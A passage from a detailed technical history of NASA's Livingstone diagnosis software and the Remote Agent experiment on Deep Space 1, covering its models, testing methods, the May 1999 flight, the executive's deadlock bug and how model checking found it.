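How Livingstone ranks possible repairs matters most when a repair is irreversible. Some valves on Cassini's main engines were driven by an explosive charge and could change position only once, while others could open and close repeatedly. If one engine failed, Williams and Nayak wanted Livingstone to start the other by firing as few explosive valves as possible.

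Livingstone can sometimes recommend a repair without settling on a diagnosis. In one scenario for Deep Space 1, a pointing error showed that one of two thruster valves had stuck closed, but not which one. Livingstone recommended a different way of controlling the spacecraft's attitude that would work in either case.

Bernard and colleagues argued that using one model and one search for both diagnosis and repair made the whole system more robust, because each use tested the other. Sharing a model also means that a mistake in it can produce a wrong diagnosis and then a repair that seems to fit that diagnosis.

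### Slow leaks and discarded histories

The unknown mode only partly protects against an incomplete model. It lets Livingstone detect a failure that the model doesn't include, but not predict what the failed component will do next. It doesn't help if the engineers described normal behaviour wrongly, in which case Livingstone may report a fault in healthy equipment or treat a faulty reading as normal.

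Sorting readings into ranges also discards information. If a monitor labels every tank pressure between two limits as nominal, a slow leak has no effect on the diagnosis until the pressure crosses the lower limit. Engineers can write a monitor that measures the rate of change, but this moves more of the diagnosis out of the model and into separate code.

Livingstone also had trouble with changes that no command caused. A relief valve, for example, opens by itself when the pressure gets too high. Its models could represent sudden failures at any time, but not normal, automatic changes like this one.

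Livingstone was fast because it considered only the current state and the next one, and carried forward only the likely explanations. This created another weakness. If a component failed in an unlikely way, Livingstone could drop the correct explanation because a sensor fault seemed more probable. A later reading might rule out the sensor fault, but by then Livingstone would no longer be tracking the correct explanation.

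Livingstone 2, a new version in C++, kept several possible histories of the spacecraft, each with its own sequence of modes, and could revise an earlier diagnosis when new readings contradicted it. It could also diagnose one component while another was still changing, whereas the original had to wait until the whole spacecraft had settled after a command.

NASA planned to use Livingstone on two experimental vehicles, the X-34, a reusable launch vehicle, and the X-37, a spaceplane. Hayden, Sweet and Shulman report in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment* that both programs ended before the vehicles flew. The team still completed the X-34 experiment, using detailed simulated data for the engine's propellant feed system.

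### Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing-1

NASA uploaded Livingstone 2 in 2004 to Earth Observing-1, a satellite that had been photographing Earth since 2000. The software ran alongside a program that planned the satellite's observations. The diagnosis project took a year and cost more than $500,000, according to Nextgov's *NASA software finds satellite problems* (2004).

The model covered the satellite's two imaging instruments and its data recorder. Its developers left out attitude control and the power system, whose continuous behaviour was hard to divide into modes. This made the task easier, but faults in either system can endanger a whole satellite.

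The team simulated 15 faults by altering the readings on board. The faults included instrument covers that stuck open, closed or partway, failed position sensors, power that would not switch on or off, and a recorder that did not record. Two further tests had no fault. Livingstone 2 passed 16 of the 17 tests. It missed a fault in a gate that controls the flow of image data. The satellite sent a command to enable the gate, then sent another to disable it before any reading from the first had arrived. The gate ended up disabled, as expected, so Livingstone 2 had no evidence that the gate had never been enabled.

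In *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One*, Hayden, Sweet and colleagues counted an initial test as a success if the diagnosis included the simulated fault and every other candidate was also possible, even if it did not identify a single cause. Livingstone 2 could often narrow a failure down only to a component or its sensor. It ranked candidates with small whole numbers that roughly represented their probabilities, so a double fault ranked below a single one.

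In one test, Livingstone 2 used later evidence to choose between two explanations for a fault. A sensor reported that an instrument's cover had not fully opened, so either the sensor was wrong or the cover had stuck partway. Later the satellite closed the cover, and another sensor confirmed that it was fully closed. A cover stuck partway could not have closed, so Livingstone 2 dropped that explanation and kept the sensor fault.

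After the simulated faults, the team left Livingstone 2 running for longer periods, totalling at least 143 days. The longest lasted 55 days. No real fault occurred in the equipment it was monitoring during these runs. Hayden and colleagues therefore showed that it could run for months on a slow space processor, but not that it could diagnose a real fault.

Livingstone 2 raised two false alarms, both caused by missing or late information. In one, it received readings from a radio transmission without the commands that had started it. In the other, the processor was so busy that news of a command arrived about three tenths of a second after its effect. The report's conclusion describes the 55-day run as free of false alarms, but its detailed results place the second alarm at the end of that run. In 1999, a missing sensor message on Deep Space 1 had also caused the original Livingstone to misjudge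 the spacecraft's state.

To reduce such errors, the developers added temporary modes such as "opening" and "closing" between the settled ones. The model makes no prediction about readings in a temporary mode, so a half-open cover does not look like a fault. A timer then moves the component to its settled mode and the checks resume. On Earth Observing-1 the delays ranged from 8 to 40 seconds, because the processor often fell behind. Such delays are acceptable for an instrument cover but much too long for a fault that requires action within milliseconds.

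Livingstone 2 had no authority to repair anything on the satellite. Recovery would have required another running copy of the program, and there was little backup equipment to switch to. The program also could not determine how serious a fault was. Once it reported a fault, it normally kept reporting it until someone shut the program down, even if the component had recovered.

The satellite's ordinary fault protection used monitors, which usually check one reading each. One monitor, for example, warned of low battery charge and shut equipment down if the charge fell further. A power failure could set off many monitors at once without showing the cause. By contrast, in a test where an instrument's power had failed, Livingstone 2 reported the power fault rather than a fault in the cover, which had failed to move as a result.

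Engineers could easily read and check a simple monitor, and switch it off individually. One monitor on Earth Observing-1 reacted whenever the satellite began to turn towards the Sun with its instrument covers open. The turn was harmless in Earth's shadow, so operators disabled the monitor for that manoeuvre and re-enabled it afterwards. Hayden and colleagues expected a single model to be easier to manage than a growing collection of such rules, but they had not yet shown this for a very large system, and they lacked the resources to model everything the existing monitors covered.

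### Checking the models

The case for Livingstone depended on its models being right. Hayden and colleagues gave the example of Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, probably because its software mistook a brief sensor signal for touchdown and shut down the engine too early. They argued that a model connecting altitude with touchdown would have exposed the contradiction. This would have worked only if the modellers had thought to connect the two. Engineers had written a requirement to ignore the touchdown sensors above 40 metres, but it never reached the software requirements, and a modeller could have overlooked it too.

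Testing alone cannot find every such gap. Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* describes an alternative, model checking, in which a program explores all the states a system can reach and looks for any that break a stated requirement. People usually have to translate the software into a suitable form first, which can take weeks or months. Livingstone's models were already state machines, so researchers could write a program to translate them.

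Pecheur's *Verification of Intelligent Control Software* reports that engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center used the translator on a model of a plant for making rocket fuel from the Martian atmosphere. The model had 10¹⁷ states, and the checker returned a result in less than a minute. A later version with about 10⁵⁵ states took minutes. The checker can handle so many states because it represents whole groups of them as logical conditions. The fuel plant was also a favourable case because every state was at most three transitions from the start.

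When the checker finds a problem, it prints the states that led to it, and the engineer has to work out which parts matter. The checker cannot detect that a model describes the wrong hardware unless the error violates one of the requirements.

Another tool, Livingstone PathFinder, tested the actual diagnosis program. It connected Livingstone to a simulated vehicle, ran many combinations of commands and faults, and compared each diagnosis with the fault it had introduced. The researchers applied it to the X-34 model, which had 535 components. By default, though, the simulator used the same model as the diagnosis program. If the model gave a valve the wrong behaviour, the simulated valve would behave the same wrong way, and the diagnosis would appear correct. Engineers could supply a different model for the simulator, but they had to write it first.

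Model checking can also show whether a spacecraft has enough sensors. The checker gives two copies of the model the same commands and searches for a case in which both produce the same readings while one is healthy and the other has a dangerous fault. If such a case exists, no diagnosis program could tell the two apart. The researchers could run this check on large Livingstone models in seconds. It is most valuable before launch, while engineers can still add a sensor.

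### After Livingstone

Williams later moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where his group developed Titan, a system that combined diagnosis with an executive. Engineers program Titan in terms of the states they want, including ones that no sensor measures directly, such as an engine being ready to fire. Titan estimates the current state and works out the commands that lead to the next one. It could plan several steps, such as switching on a valve's driver before opening the valve, whereas Livingstone looked only for repairs that would work in a single step.

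Ames based requirements for the Hybrid Diagnostic Engine (HyDE) on the weaknesses of Livingstone 2. A hybrid model keeps the separate modes but adds equations for the continuous behaviour within each. For example, it can predict how the pressure in a tank should change from minute to minute, so a slow leak can show up as a growing difference from the prediction long before the pressure reaches a limit. However, engineers have to supply more accurate figures. They also have to decide how large a difference counts as a fault, which brings back some of the false alarms that Livingstone's rougher descriptions avoided.

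JPL tested another model-based diagnosis program, MONSID, in 2020. NASA slides describe a demonstration in which it worked with an onboard planner and a navigation program. The team introduced faults, including noise and errors in the speed readings of the wheels that turn a spacecraft, which led the planner to make different decisions. The slides call the demonstration a success but propose only modest next steps: helping engineers check a system before flight, analysing mission data on the ground, and perhaps running on a spacecraft in "shadow mode", making diagnoses without acting on them.

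## Limits and tests before Remote Agent could fly

Remote Agent would command a working spacecraft rather than run in shadow mode, and that spacecraft was due to meet an asteroid in July 1999, two months after the experiment. Remote Agent's developers first had to limit its authority, show the Deep Space 1 project that operators could take back control at any time, and test the software on simulators that other teams also needed.

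### What Remote Agent could command

During its few days of cruise, Remote Agent could command only the ion engine, the camera, attitude control and some power switches, and these only in limited ways. It could point the main antenna at Earth, which was also the direction for thrusting, or the camera at one of the navigation asteroids. Livingstone's model included some switches that Remote Agent could not operate, so that Livingstone could request an end to the experiment if the power system was in a state outside its scope.

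All messages between Remote Agent and the flight software went through a manager program that was part of the flight software and already on board at launch. When the experiment ended, on schedule or on an operator's order, the manager cut off Remote Agent's messages before stopping Remote Agent itself, so it could not send another command even if it was slow to stop. Ground controllers or fault protection could also shut it off with a single command. Nayak and colleagues say this tight control was important in convincing the project that controllers could easily recover the spacecraft.

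The team set Remote Agent to react to faults slightly sooner than fault protection would, so it had the first chance to repair them. If Remote Agent took too long, fault protection would shut it off and deal with the fault. This protected the spacecraft from a failed repair, but fault protection could not check whether a plan was good.

### Six levels of autonomy

The 1995 prototype could only run with complete autonomy. Once its developers began working with ground operators, Pell and colleagues report, they added ways to command it in more or less detail and to correct its picture of the spacecraft, for example by telling it that a sensor was faulty. Bernard and colleagues list six levels at which a mission could use the result:

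| Level | Prepared on the ground | Planner on board | Executive on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individual commands | Not used | Not used |
| 2 | A command sequence | Not used | Executes the sequence |
| 3 | A complete plan | Not used | Executes the plan |
| 4 | A complete plan, sent as goals | Confirms the plan and passes it on | Executes the plan |
| 5 | A plan with some goals left open | Completes the plan | Executes the plan |
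| 6 | Goals | Creates the plan | Executes the plan |

The team planned to start at level 3, with a 12-hour scenario that used a plan made on Earth and involved no thrusting. If that went well, a six-day scenario would follow at level 6. Even level 3 differed substantially from a command sequence, because the executive still chose exact times and carried out repairs on board. But people could read the whole plan before the spacecraft received it.

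In March 1999 the Deep Space 1 project no longer wanted Remote Agent to switch the camera off after each use, because of concerns about temperature. It also cut the thrusting from about four days to at most 12 hours, to keep the spacecraft on course for the asteroid. The team responded by compressing the six-day scenario into two days. They also extended a simulated failure, in which the camera's switch stuck on for a while, to last the whole scenario, so Remote Agent could never turn the camera off.

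### Too many behaviours, too few testbeds

Engineers can test a command sequence by running it. Pecheur gives three reasons this works poorly for autonomous software. The software makes its own choices, so testers cannot easily steer it into the situation they want to examine. It also has to respond to any combination of events, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the system. Finally, its parts run at the same time and can interact in a different order on each run, so a test may pass on one run and fail on another with identical inputs.

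The most realistic testbeds could run the fewest tests. They ran no faster than real time and were hard to set up correctly, and the whole project was competing for them. The Remote Agent team managed ten tests in four weeks on one of them, the Hotbench.

The team therefore chose the scenarios it expected to fly, varied them, and ran each variation on the simplest platform that could give a trustworthy answer. There were seven platforms, counting the spacecraft:

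| Platform | Equipment | Formal tests |
|---|---|---|
| UNIX workstations | Ordinary computers, the team's own simulators | 269 of the planner, repeated for six releases |
| Babybed (two copies) | A faster processor than the spacecraft's, the team's simulators | More than 300, repeated for six releases |
| Radbed | Flight processor, the team's simulators | Shared the Babybed's tests |
| Papabed | Flight processor, the project's simulators | 6 or 10, run once |
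| Hotbench | Flight processor, spare flight hardware, the project's simulators | 10, repeated for two releases |
| Deep Space 1 testbed | Flight processor, spare flight hardware, the project's simulators | 2, on the final release |
| Spacecraft | Flight hardware | The experiment itself |

Bernard and colleagues give both figures for the Papabed. On the first three platforms, the simulator could skip idle time, so a six-day scenario took less than an hour. Skipping idle time didn't speed up the planner, which spends its time computing, but the workstations were about 35 times as fast as the flight computer.

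The team justified relying on the simpler platforms on the grounds that Remote Agent exchanged the same messages with the flight software on all of them, and only the realism of the replies changed. The results mostly supported this. The Papabed tests, which covered the most likely and most damaging failures, found no bugs, probably because the team had already tested those responses on the Babybed. But Remote Agent did not run with the actual flight software until November 1998, a month after Deep Space 1 launched. The team learned some details of that software's behavior only then, and was still changing the executive's models in the last months before the experiment.

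The team reserved the Hotbench and the Deep Space 1 testbed for testing expected scenarios and safety. Because operators could shut Remote Agent off, it could endanger the spacecraft only by using too much memory, processor time or radio capacity, or by issuing a harmful command. To test the resource limits, the team had Remote Agent run a script that deliberately used up those resources. To look for harmful commands, the engineers responsible for each part of the spacecraft reviewed the commands from the expected scenarios, and a program checked them against the flight rules. These checks gave much less assurance about commands in unexpected scenarios. The operations team also held two dress rehearsals, the second covering the whole two-day scenario.

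### What the tests found

Between April 1997 and April 1999, developers and testers filed 580 problem reports. The planner accounted for 233 of them, the executive for 100, Livingstone for 85 and the system as a whole for 77. The rest concerned the simulator (30), the manager program (22), communication (22) and other matters (11). Most reports described bugs, but some were requests or reminders. The number of bugs was probably higher, since Nayak and colleagues say that more than 800 were found in six months and that developers often fixed bugs without filing a report.

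Livingstone was the most stable of the three programs. Its technology was mature, and its task hardly changed during the project. Engineers could also test most parts of its model and the executive's model separately. Testing parts separately revealed less about the planner's model, because a longer turn could delay a picture, which could delay thrusting.

*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes how the team chose its planner tests. They reduced the planner's inputs to 20 parameters, such as the starting time, the number of asteroids and the length of a turn, and picked a few values for each. They could not test every combination. One set of tests changed a single parameter at a time from a case known to work. Another set made sure every pair of values occurred together in at least one test, which takes few tests even with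 dozens of parameters.

One bug that this method missed depended on three quantities: how long the ion engine took to start, how soon the next period for navigation pictures began, and how long the turn to the first asteroid took. As a simplified illustration, suppose that each can only be short or long. There are eight combinations, but these four tests include every possible pair:

| Test | Engine start | Time until pictures | Turn |
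|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long | Long | Long |
| 2 | Long | Short | Short |
| 3 | Short | Long | Short |
| 4 | Short | Short | Long |

All four tests pass if the planner fails only when the engine starts slowly, the pictures are due soon and the turn is long. The team found the real bug by luck while integrating the software.

Even so, the two sets of tests together found 74 of the 84 known bugs that caused the most important failures, in which the planner ran out of time or produced an incorrect plan. They found only about half of the bugs in its interfaces and search engine. Changing single values revealed 104 bugs and testing pairs revealed only 25 more, so testing every group of three would probably have added even fewer. Smith and colleagues could not say how much of the planner's possible behaviour their tests had covered, because they knew of no way to measure this for planners.

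No way of combining test values could make up for leaving out important ones. The longest turn tested lasted 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour. These long turns contributed to the planner's late failures, as did the loss of slack in the two-day scenario.

More tests would have needed more people. A round of 289 planner tests took nearly six weeks of work, but running them took only about half a day. Updating the tests and tools after changes to the model and the planner's inputs took about three weeks, and working out why tests had failed took one and a half.

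### Replanning at any second

By the time these planner problems were found, the team could no longer test the two-day scenario as broadly as the earlier ones. It concentrated on whether the planner could always produce a new plan if a failure forced Remote Agent to abandon its current one. A failure could come at any time, so the new plan might have to start at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days.

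The team first adjusted the scenario to avoid combinations of constraints known to cause trouble. It then looked for the start times at which the plan's structure would change. If the hour for navigation begins at 14:00, for example, plans that start at 10:00 and 11:00 will contain the same activities in the same order, with different amounts of waiting. A plan that starts at 14:30 has less time for pictures and may have to leave some out. The structure therefore changes somewhere between 11:00 and 14:30, and a few tests near that boundary should reveal more than thousands farther away.

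The engineers identified 25 such boundaries by hand and wrote 88 tests for plans starting at, near or between them, or about one test for every 2,000 possible starting times. The tests revealed two new bugs. From the results, the team calculated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 percent of starting times, or about 14 minutes of the two days.

That was a small risk for this experiment. If the planner found no plan, the spacecraft could wait safely in standby indefinitely, and the team prepared procedures for continuing from there. But the estimate was valid only if the engineers had found all the boundaries, and it covered only changes in the starting time. A mission that changed its goals every week would have had to repeat the analysis every week, which experts in 1999 had to do by hand.

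### Leaving bugs alone

Until the end of 1998, the team fixed the bugs it found. From January 1999, each fix needed approval from a change control board of senior project members, who examined the exact lines of code and voted. The board refused 18 of 66 requests, including 8 of the last 20 and 6 of the last 10.

The board was reacting to the shortage of testing time. Any fix to software that had already passed several rounds of tests might introduce a new bug, and the only way to find out was to repeat the tests. With ten tests a month on the Hotbench, there was soon no time for that. The board therefore had to choose between a modified program with little testing and a well-tested program with a known bug. If the team knew what triggered the bug, it could often keep the trigger out of the scenario. In some cases it wrote a flight rule forbidding the situation instead of correcting the model.

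This reasoning was sound only for bugs whose triggers people controlled. They chose the goals and the simulated failures, so they could avoid a bug that depended on either, but not one that depended on a real failure or on the exact timing of events inside the computer. Each restriction also made Remote Agent a little less autonomous, because people on Earth had to remember what not to ask it to do.

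### Cost and lessons

Remote Agent cost about $8 million from the 1995 prototype to the end of the experiment. Formal testing took four engineers working half-time for six months, or one person-year. That figure excludes the developers' testing during integration, which found many of the bugs.

Bernard and colleagues hoped that reusing the reasoning engines would make later missions cheaper. They also reported that the models had needed little adjustment as engineers learned more about the spacecraft. This is convincing for Livingstone and the executive, whose models stayed the same for a year and a half, but less so for the planner. About 45 percent of the planner's problem reports concerned its model. The team had to revise that model to help the search finish in time, although separate heuristics were supposed to do this.

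Small changes to a model took a lot of work because its parts could interact in unexpected ways, especially when different people had built them on different unstated assumptions. Late in the project, the team left some new requirements out of the models because it lacked the resources to retest them. Even a simple test could be slow. Testers had to run a scenario for at least six hours to see how Remote Agent handled a thruster failure during a turn, because the first turn came that late. The team wanted better tools for checking models and building new scenarios, and wanted spacecraft engineers to write the models themselves. Only one or two people on the team knew how to write the file of goals that commanded Remote Agent.

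The developers were most critical of how they had tested the engines. They had designed their formal tests for the models and assumed that those tests would exercise the engines too. That was reasonable for code that had worked for years with many models, but some of Remote Agent's code was new, and a timing error in the executive went undetected in every test and stopped the plan in flight. Bernard and colleagues recommended that future teams test the engines thoroughly before building any models, and use mathematical methods to check the logic of programs that do several things at once. They expected this to be expensive, but several missions could share the cost.

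## The flight of May 1999 and the deadlock

The Deep Space 1 project had set aside three weeks for Remote Agent, starting on 10 May 1999, which left time to repeat the experiment if something went wrong. By 4 May the operations team had patched the main flight software so that Remote Agent could work with it. On 6 May the team began transmitting Remote Agent's files. That evening, during the transmission, fault protection detected a problem and put the spacecraft into a safe configuration.

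The Deep Space Network had broken off a transmission just beforehand. Rayman wrote on 15 May that such interruptions happened occasionally and nobody had ever linked one to a spacecraft problem, but engineers were looking into a connection. They had the spacecraft back in its normal cruise state by the afternoon after the problem, but the software change was lost. They had to transmit and install it again, which took until 11 May.

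Bernard and colleagues estimate that the full recovery took about a week. The flight team lost that time from its preparations for the July asteroid encounter, so the project also took back the third week of the experiment, leaving only the week of 17 May. The project agreed to skip the 12-hour run, which would have used a plan made on Earth, and go straight to the two-day run.

Bernard and colleagues call this strong evidence that the project already trusted the software. It is some evidence, because the managers could have kept the easier run and dropped the harder one. But they also knew that operators could shut Remote Agent off with one command in either run.

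### Twenty hours in control

Telemetry confirming that Remote Agent had taken control reached Earth at 11:04 am Pacific time on Monday, 17 May. The planner started on its first plan, and the team followed the search on a graph that plotted the number of steps taken against depth in the plan. A search that never backtracks draws a straight diagonal. The line from the spacecraft soon bent away from the diagonal because the planner was backtracking much more than it had in a ground test the day before. In that test, the team had run what it believed was the same problem on the Papabed, the testbed with a flight processor and simulated hardware.

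This was alarming, because in the last months before the flight the planner had often thrashed until its time ran out. This time it produced a correct plan. The team later found that the spacecraft and the Papabed had different versions of the file listing the asteroids for AutoNav, Deep Space 1's navigation program, to photograph, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem from the one in the rehearsal.

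Rayman took the episode as a sign of robustness, as did Bernard and colleagues, and the planner had coped with a set of requests that nobody had tried. The episode was also a mistake in the preparations, because nobody had noticed that the two files differed. The developers admitted that their unease mirrored the objections of autonomy's critics. They answered that testing had already shown how the planner handled each individual picture, and that confidence in the parts could build confidence in the whole. Their tests also give a reason for doubt, since one of the planner's bugs had appeared only when three quantities combined in a particular way.

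The plan called for switching the camera off after use. A simulated fault kept the switch on, and after several attempts to turn the camera off, the executive gave up the plan. The planner produced a second plan that left the camera on and allowed for the power it used. The developers had built the two-day scenario around a stuck camera switch and had rehearsed it, but the software had no advance information about the fault. Rayman, writing that evening, called the fault a surprise from the operations team.

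Remote Agent then carried out the second plan. It turned the spacecraft towards the asteroids and took the pictures. The spacecraft could not communicate with Earth during this time. Remote Agent then turned it to the thrust direction, went through the engine's starting procedure and began thrusting. The team estimated that Remote Agent had met about 70 percent of its objectives by this point.

### The engine stays on

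At about 7 am on Tuesday, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not commanded the engine to shut down when it should have. Regular signals showed that its programs were still running, and the spacecraft was healthy. But the messages that normally marked each step of the plan had stopped. This ruled out both a single lost command and an aborted plan, which Remote Agent would have reported.

Because the spacecraft was in no danger, operators left Remote Agent running while they investigated, instead of ending the experiment at once. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan but could still accept direct commands, so they used these to query its internal state. Rayman thought it fortunate that they had waited, because some of the replies gave clues to the cause.

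SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999) reports that a command from the ground halted the experiment at 4:10 pm. The engine shut down through a backup command that Remote Agent had issued when it turned the engine on. By late afternoon the team had found the fault in the executive's code.

JPL's press release *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) gave Remote Agent much of the credit for the diagnosis. In it, the planner's developer Nicola Muscettola said that the software had supplied a list of possible reasons for the bug. According to the technical reports, however, people rather than Remote Agent worked out the cause from telemetry and the replies to their commands. Good telemetry allowed them to do this within a day.

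### A race between two threads

The processor switched rapidly between the executive's threads, and programmers normally cannot control exactly when it switches. A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on this timing. Pecheur's *Model Checking for Autonomy Software* gives an example in which two processes each read a shared number and write back that number plus one. If the number starts at 0, it should end at 2. But if both processes read the 0 before either writes, both write 1 and the number ends at 1.

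The usual remedy is a critical section, a stretch of code that a thread must finish before any other thread can touch the same data. If reading and writing together form one critical section, the answer is always 2. On Deep Space 1, a missing critical section allowed a race that ended in a deadlock, in which threads wait for each other and none can continue.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, prints the faulty code with its identifying names removed. Two threads, here called A and B, took turns. Thread A waited for signal 1, did its work and sent signal 2. Thread B waited for signal 2, did its work and sent signal 1.

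A signal wakes only a thread that is already waiting for it, so thread A could miss a signal that came while it was busy. To prevent this, signal 1 had a counter that rose each time thread B sent it. Thread A kept the counter's value from its previous pass and compared it with the current value before waiting. If the two differed, a signal had already come and thread A did not need to wait.

The comparison and the start of the wait were separate steps, and the processor could switch threads between them. With made-up values for the counter, the failure goes like this:

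| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares its remembered value, 4, with the counter, also 4 | Busy | Thread A is about to wait, because no new signal has come |
| 2 | Paused before it begins waiting | Sends signal 1 | The counter rises to 5, but no thread is waiting, so none wakes |
| 3 | Still paused | Finds no new signal 2 and begins waiting for one | Only thread A can send signal 2 |
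| 4 | Begins waiting for signal 1 | Still waiting | Only thread B can send signal 1, so neither thread can continue |

The failure could occur only if execution switched threads in the brief gap between thread A's comparison and its wait. Thread A would have carried on if thread B's signal had come slightly earlier, because it would have found 5 in the counter. A slightly later signal would have woken it, since it would already have been waiting. A critical section around the two steps would have closed the gap.

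### Why the tests missed it

Muscettola said that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. Havelund and colleagues add that the bug did not appear in more than 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight testbed. But if every run has the same chance of failing, 3,000 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence.

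Even so, a one-in-a-thousand accident was very unlikely to happen on the only flight. Havelund and colleagues offer a more plausible explanation: conditions in flight differed from those in the ground runs. The order in which a computer switches between threads is highly sensitive to its surroundings, including the operating system and any other running programs. A gap that the threads almost never hit on the testbeds could be easier to hit on the spacecraft, and repeating the tests on the same testbeds would not have revealed this.

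In an interview for Bell's *LISP in Space*, Ron Garret, who wrote the executive's language, recalled that the language was designed to make deadlocks impossible and that a formal proof supported this. "We were very confident that it was going to work and it didn't work," he said. Such a guarantee holds only for code that stays within the language's safe constructs. The faulty code reads the signal's counter using Lisp's notation for accessing the internals of another part of a program, which suggests that its programmer had bypassed those constructs.

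### Six more hours

On Tuesday night, the team prepared a new six-hour scenario to cover the remaining 30 percent of the objectives. It included thrusting, three simulated failures and two consecutive plans. The team also wrote a patch for the deadlock. Designing the scenario and testing it together with the patch on the Papabed took about ten hours.

Nayak, the deputy manager of Remote Agent's development, said in JPL's release that a ground team would have needed days to work out a new plan. Although that was a developer's estimate, Remote Agent did reduce the team's work, because they had to specify new goals and faults but could leave the detailed commands to the software.

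The project accepted the new scenario but refused to send the patch because it had been tested too little. Based on experience with the ground testbeds, the project judged that the bug was very unlikely to recur within six hours. This was weak evidence, since the bug had not appeared on those testbeds before the flight. One failure in about 20 hours of flight would suggest roughly a one-in-four chance of another in six hours, although a single failure is a poor basis for any estimate.

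The decision was still sensible, because a second deadlock would have done little harm. The first had left the spacecraft undamaged, and the team had prepared a procedure for meeting most of its objectives if the bug recurred. A faulty patch might have caused a failure that nobody had prepared for. The team had written a fix but used the original code for the second run, although Garret's later essay *Lisping at JPL* (2002) says they fixed the race condition during the flight.

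### The lost message

The second run started on the morning of Friday, 21 May. Rayman reported that Remote Agent responded correctly to all three simulated failures. It reactivated an electronics unit that had stopped working. It traced another problem to a sensor rather than the device the sensor was measuring. When a thruster appeared to be stuck closed, it switched to a control mode that did not use that thruster.

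Thrusting was the only planned activity in the run that did not happen. During the starting procedure, Remote Agent sent the ion engine a command but never received confirmation that the engine had carried it out. The engine had done so, but the confirmation was lost somewhere between the flight software and the manager program that passed messages to Remote Agent. The cause was still unknown when Bernard and colleagues reported on the experiment in February 2000.

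Remote Agent estimated that the engine was not ready, so it stopped sending commands to the engine and continued with the rest of the plan. Nayak and colleagues call this the correct response, and given the available information, it was. But Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state was now wrong, and nothing resent the missing message to correct it.

Regularly resending every reading would have corrected the error at the next update. The developers knew that a lost message could mislead Remote Agent, but they had considered this remedy beyond the scope of the experiment. One of their ground displays had a similar weakness. It tracked the plan by adding up individual event messages, so when some went missing during the flight, it showed the wrong state of the plan.

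### What SPIN found in 1997

Two years before the flight, Havelund's group at NASA Ames had found, in another part of the executive, almost the same mistake that caused the deadlock. They used model checking, which tries every order in which the threads can run, whereas an ordinary test tries only one. Other researchers used model checking on Livingstone's models.

The difficulty is the number of states. Pecheur notes that *K* processes with *N* states each can have up to *N*ᴷ combined states. Five threads with 20 states each could therefore have 3.2 million. To keep the number manageable, people have to remove everything irrelevant to the question from the program.

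In April and May 1997 the group examined the code for the property locks that tasks placed on conditions they needed. The group reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model for the SPIN model checker. Writing the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about another week. Each run explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in at most 20 seconds.

The group checked two requirements. Every task had to release its locks before it ended. If a locked condition failed, every task that depended on it had to stop.

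Checking the program with SPIN revealed five errors. One could leave a lock in place forever if a condition failed just as a task was releasing the lock on it. Three could let a task continue after a condition it needed had failed. The fifth only made the program do some work twice.

One of the three was in a background thread that compared the locks with the actual state of the spacecraft. The thread slept until something changed. Before sleeping, it checked a counter for changes that had occurred while it was running, but it missed any change that came between the check and the sleep. The group recommended putting the check and the wait in one critical section. The code that failed in flight also lacked such a critical section.

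The executive's programmers told the group that they would probably not have found these errors otherwise. But the software flown in 1999 contained the same mistake. Havelund and colleagues explain that their assignment was to evaluate model checking, not to validate Remote Agent, and that they lacked the people to check the whole executive. Programmers did not write the module that failed until after the study ended. Still, people could have searched the new code for this known mistake without a model checker, and after the flight they found it by reading the code.

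### The weekend exercise

On the day of the second run, the Remote Agent team gave Havelund's group the executive's source code without saying where the fault was, as a challenge to see how long formal methods would take to find it. The group decided to finish over the weekend, before the team returned from mission control. Havelund's group had heard that the failure involved communication between two processes but had no contact with the people who had diagnosed it.

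Some members read through the code on Friday afternoon and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday they gave these to their colleagues, explaining how the code was organised but not where they suspected the fault. The colleagues wrote a small model in Java. Java PathFinder, a program the group had been developing since 1997, translated the model for SPIN. By Sunday morning SPIN had reported the deadlock.

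Once the group had a narrow question, simplifying the code took only about two hours. The main problem was the counter, which could grow without limit and so produced an unlimited number of states. The group made it count from 0 to 2 and start again. They later built a tool that could replace such counters with true-or-false statements, such as whether the remembered value equals the current one. The program's decision to wait depends only on that comparison.

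The 1997 study had found the same mistake in different code, so Pecheur overstates the case in his slides by claiming that verification had found this bug "two years ago!" In the weekend exercise, the group already knew that a fault existed and roughly what kind it was, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997. They found the suspicious code themselves, then used SPIN to confirm that it could deadlock.

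That result was useful because a deadlock this rare is hard to reproduce by running the program. But it does not show that the group could have checked the entire executive before the flight. The 1997 study is better evidence for model checking because it found errors before anyone had seen them cause a failure.

### One hundred percent of the objectives

On 7 June JPL announced that Remote Agent had met 100 percent of its objectives, in a 29-hour run that began on 17 May and a six-hour run on 21 May. The first run was supposed to last 48 hours. Its 29 hours include about nine after the team noticed that the plan had stopped, so Remote Agent carried out its plans for at most 20 hours.

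The claim is nevertheless correct by the standard set before the flight. Nayak and colleagues list 13 objectives, all things Remote Agent had to do. For example, the planner had to reject low-priority goals that it could not achieve, the executive had to respond when a plan failed, and Livingstone had to confirm that commands had worked. No objective required Remote Agent to run for a certain time or without faults of its own. One demonstration of each was enough, so the thrusting in the first run counted even though the second run had none.

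The mission as a whole was held to a similar standard. Rayman, Varghese and colleagues (2000) write in *Results from the Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Mission* that even losing a New Millennium spacecraft would not necessarily have meant failure if engineers could learn what was wrong with the technology. Complete success required Deep Space 1 to demonstrate five particular technologies and any three of another six. Remote Agent was one of the six, so the mission could have succeeded completely without it. Rayman and colleagues describe Remote Agent as tested "in a restricted case" and count diagnosing the bug as a benefit.

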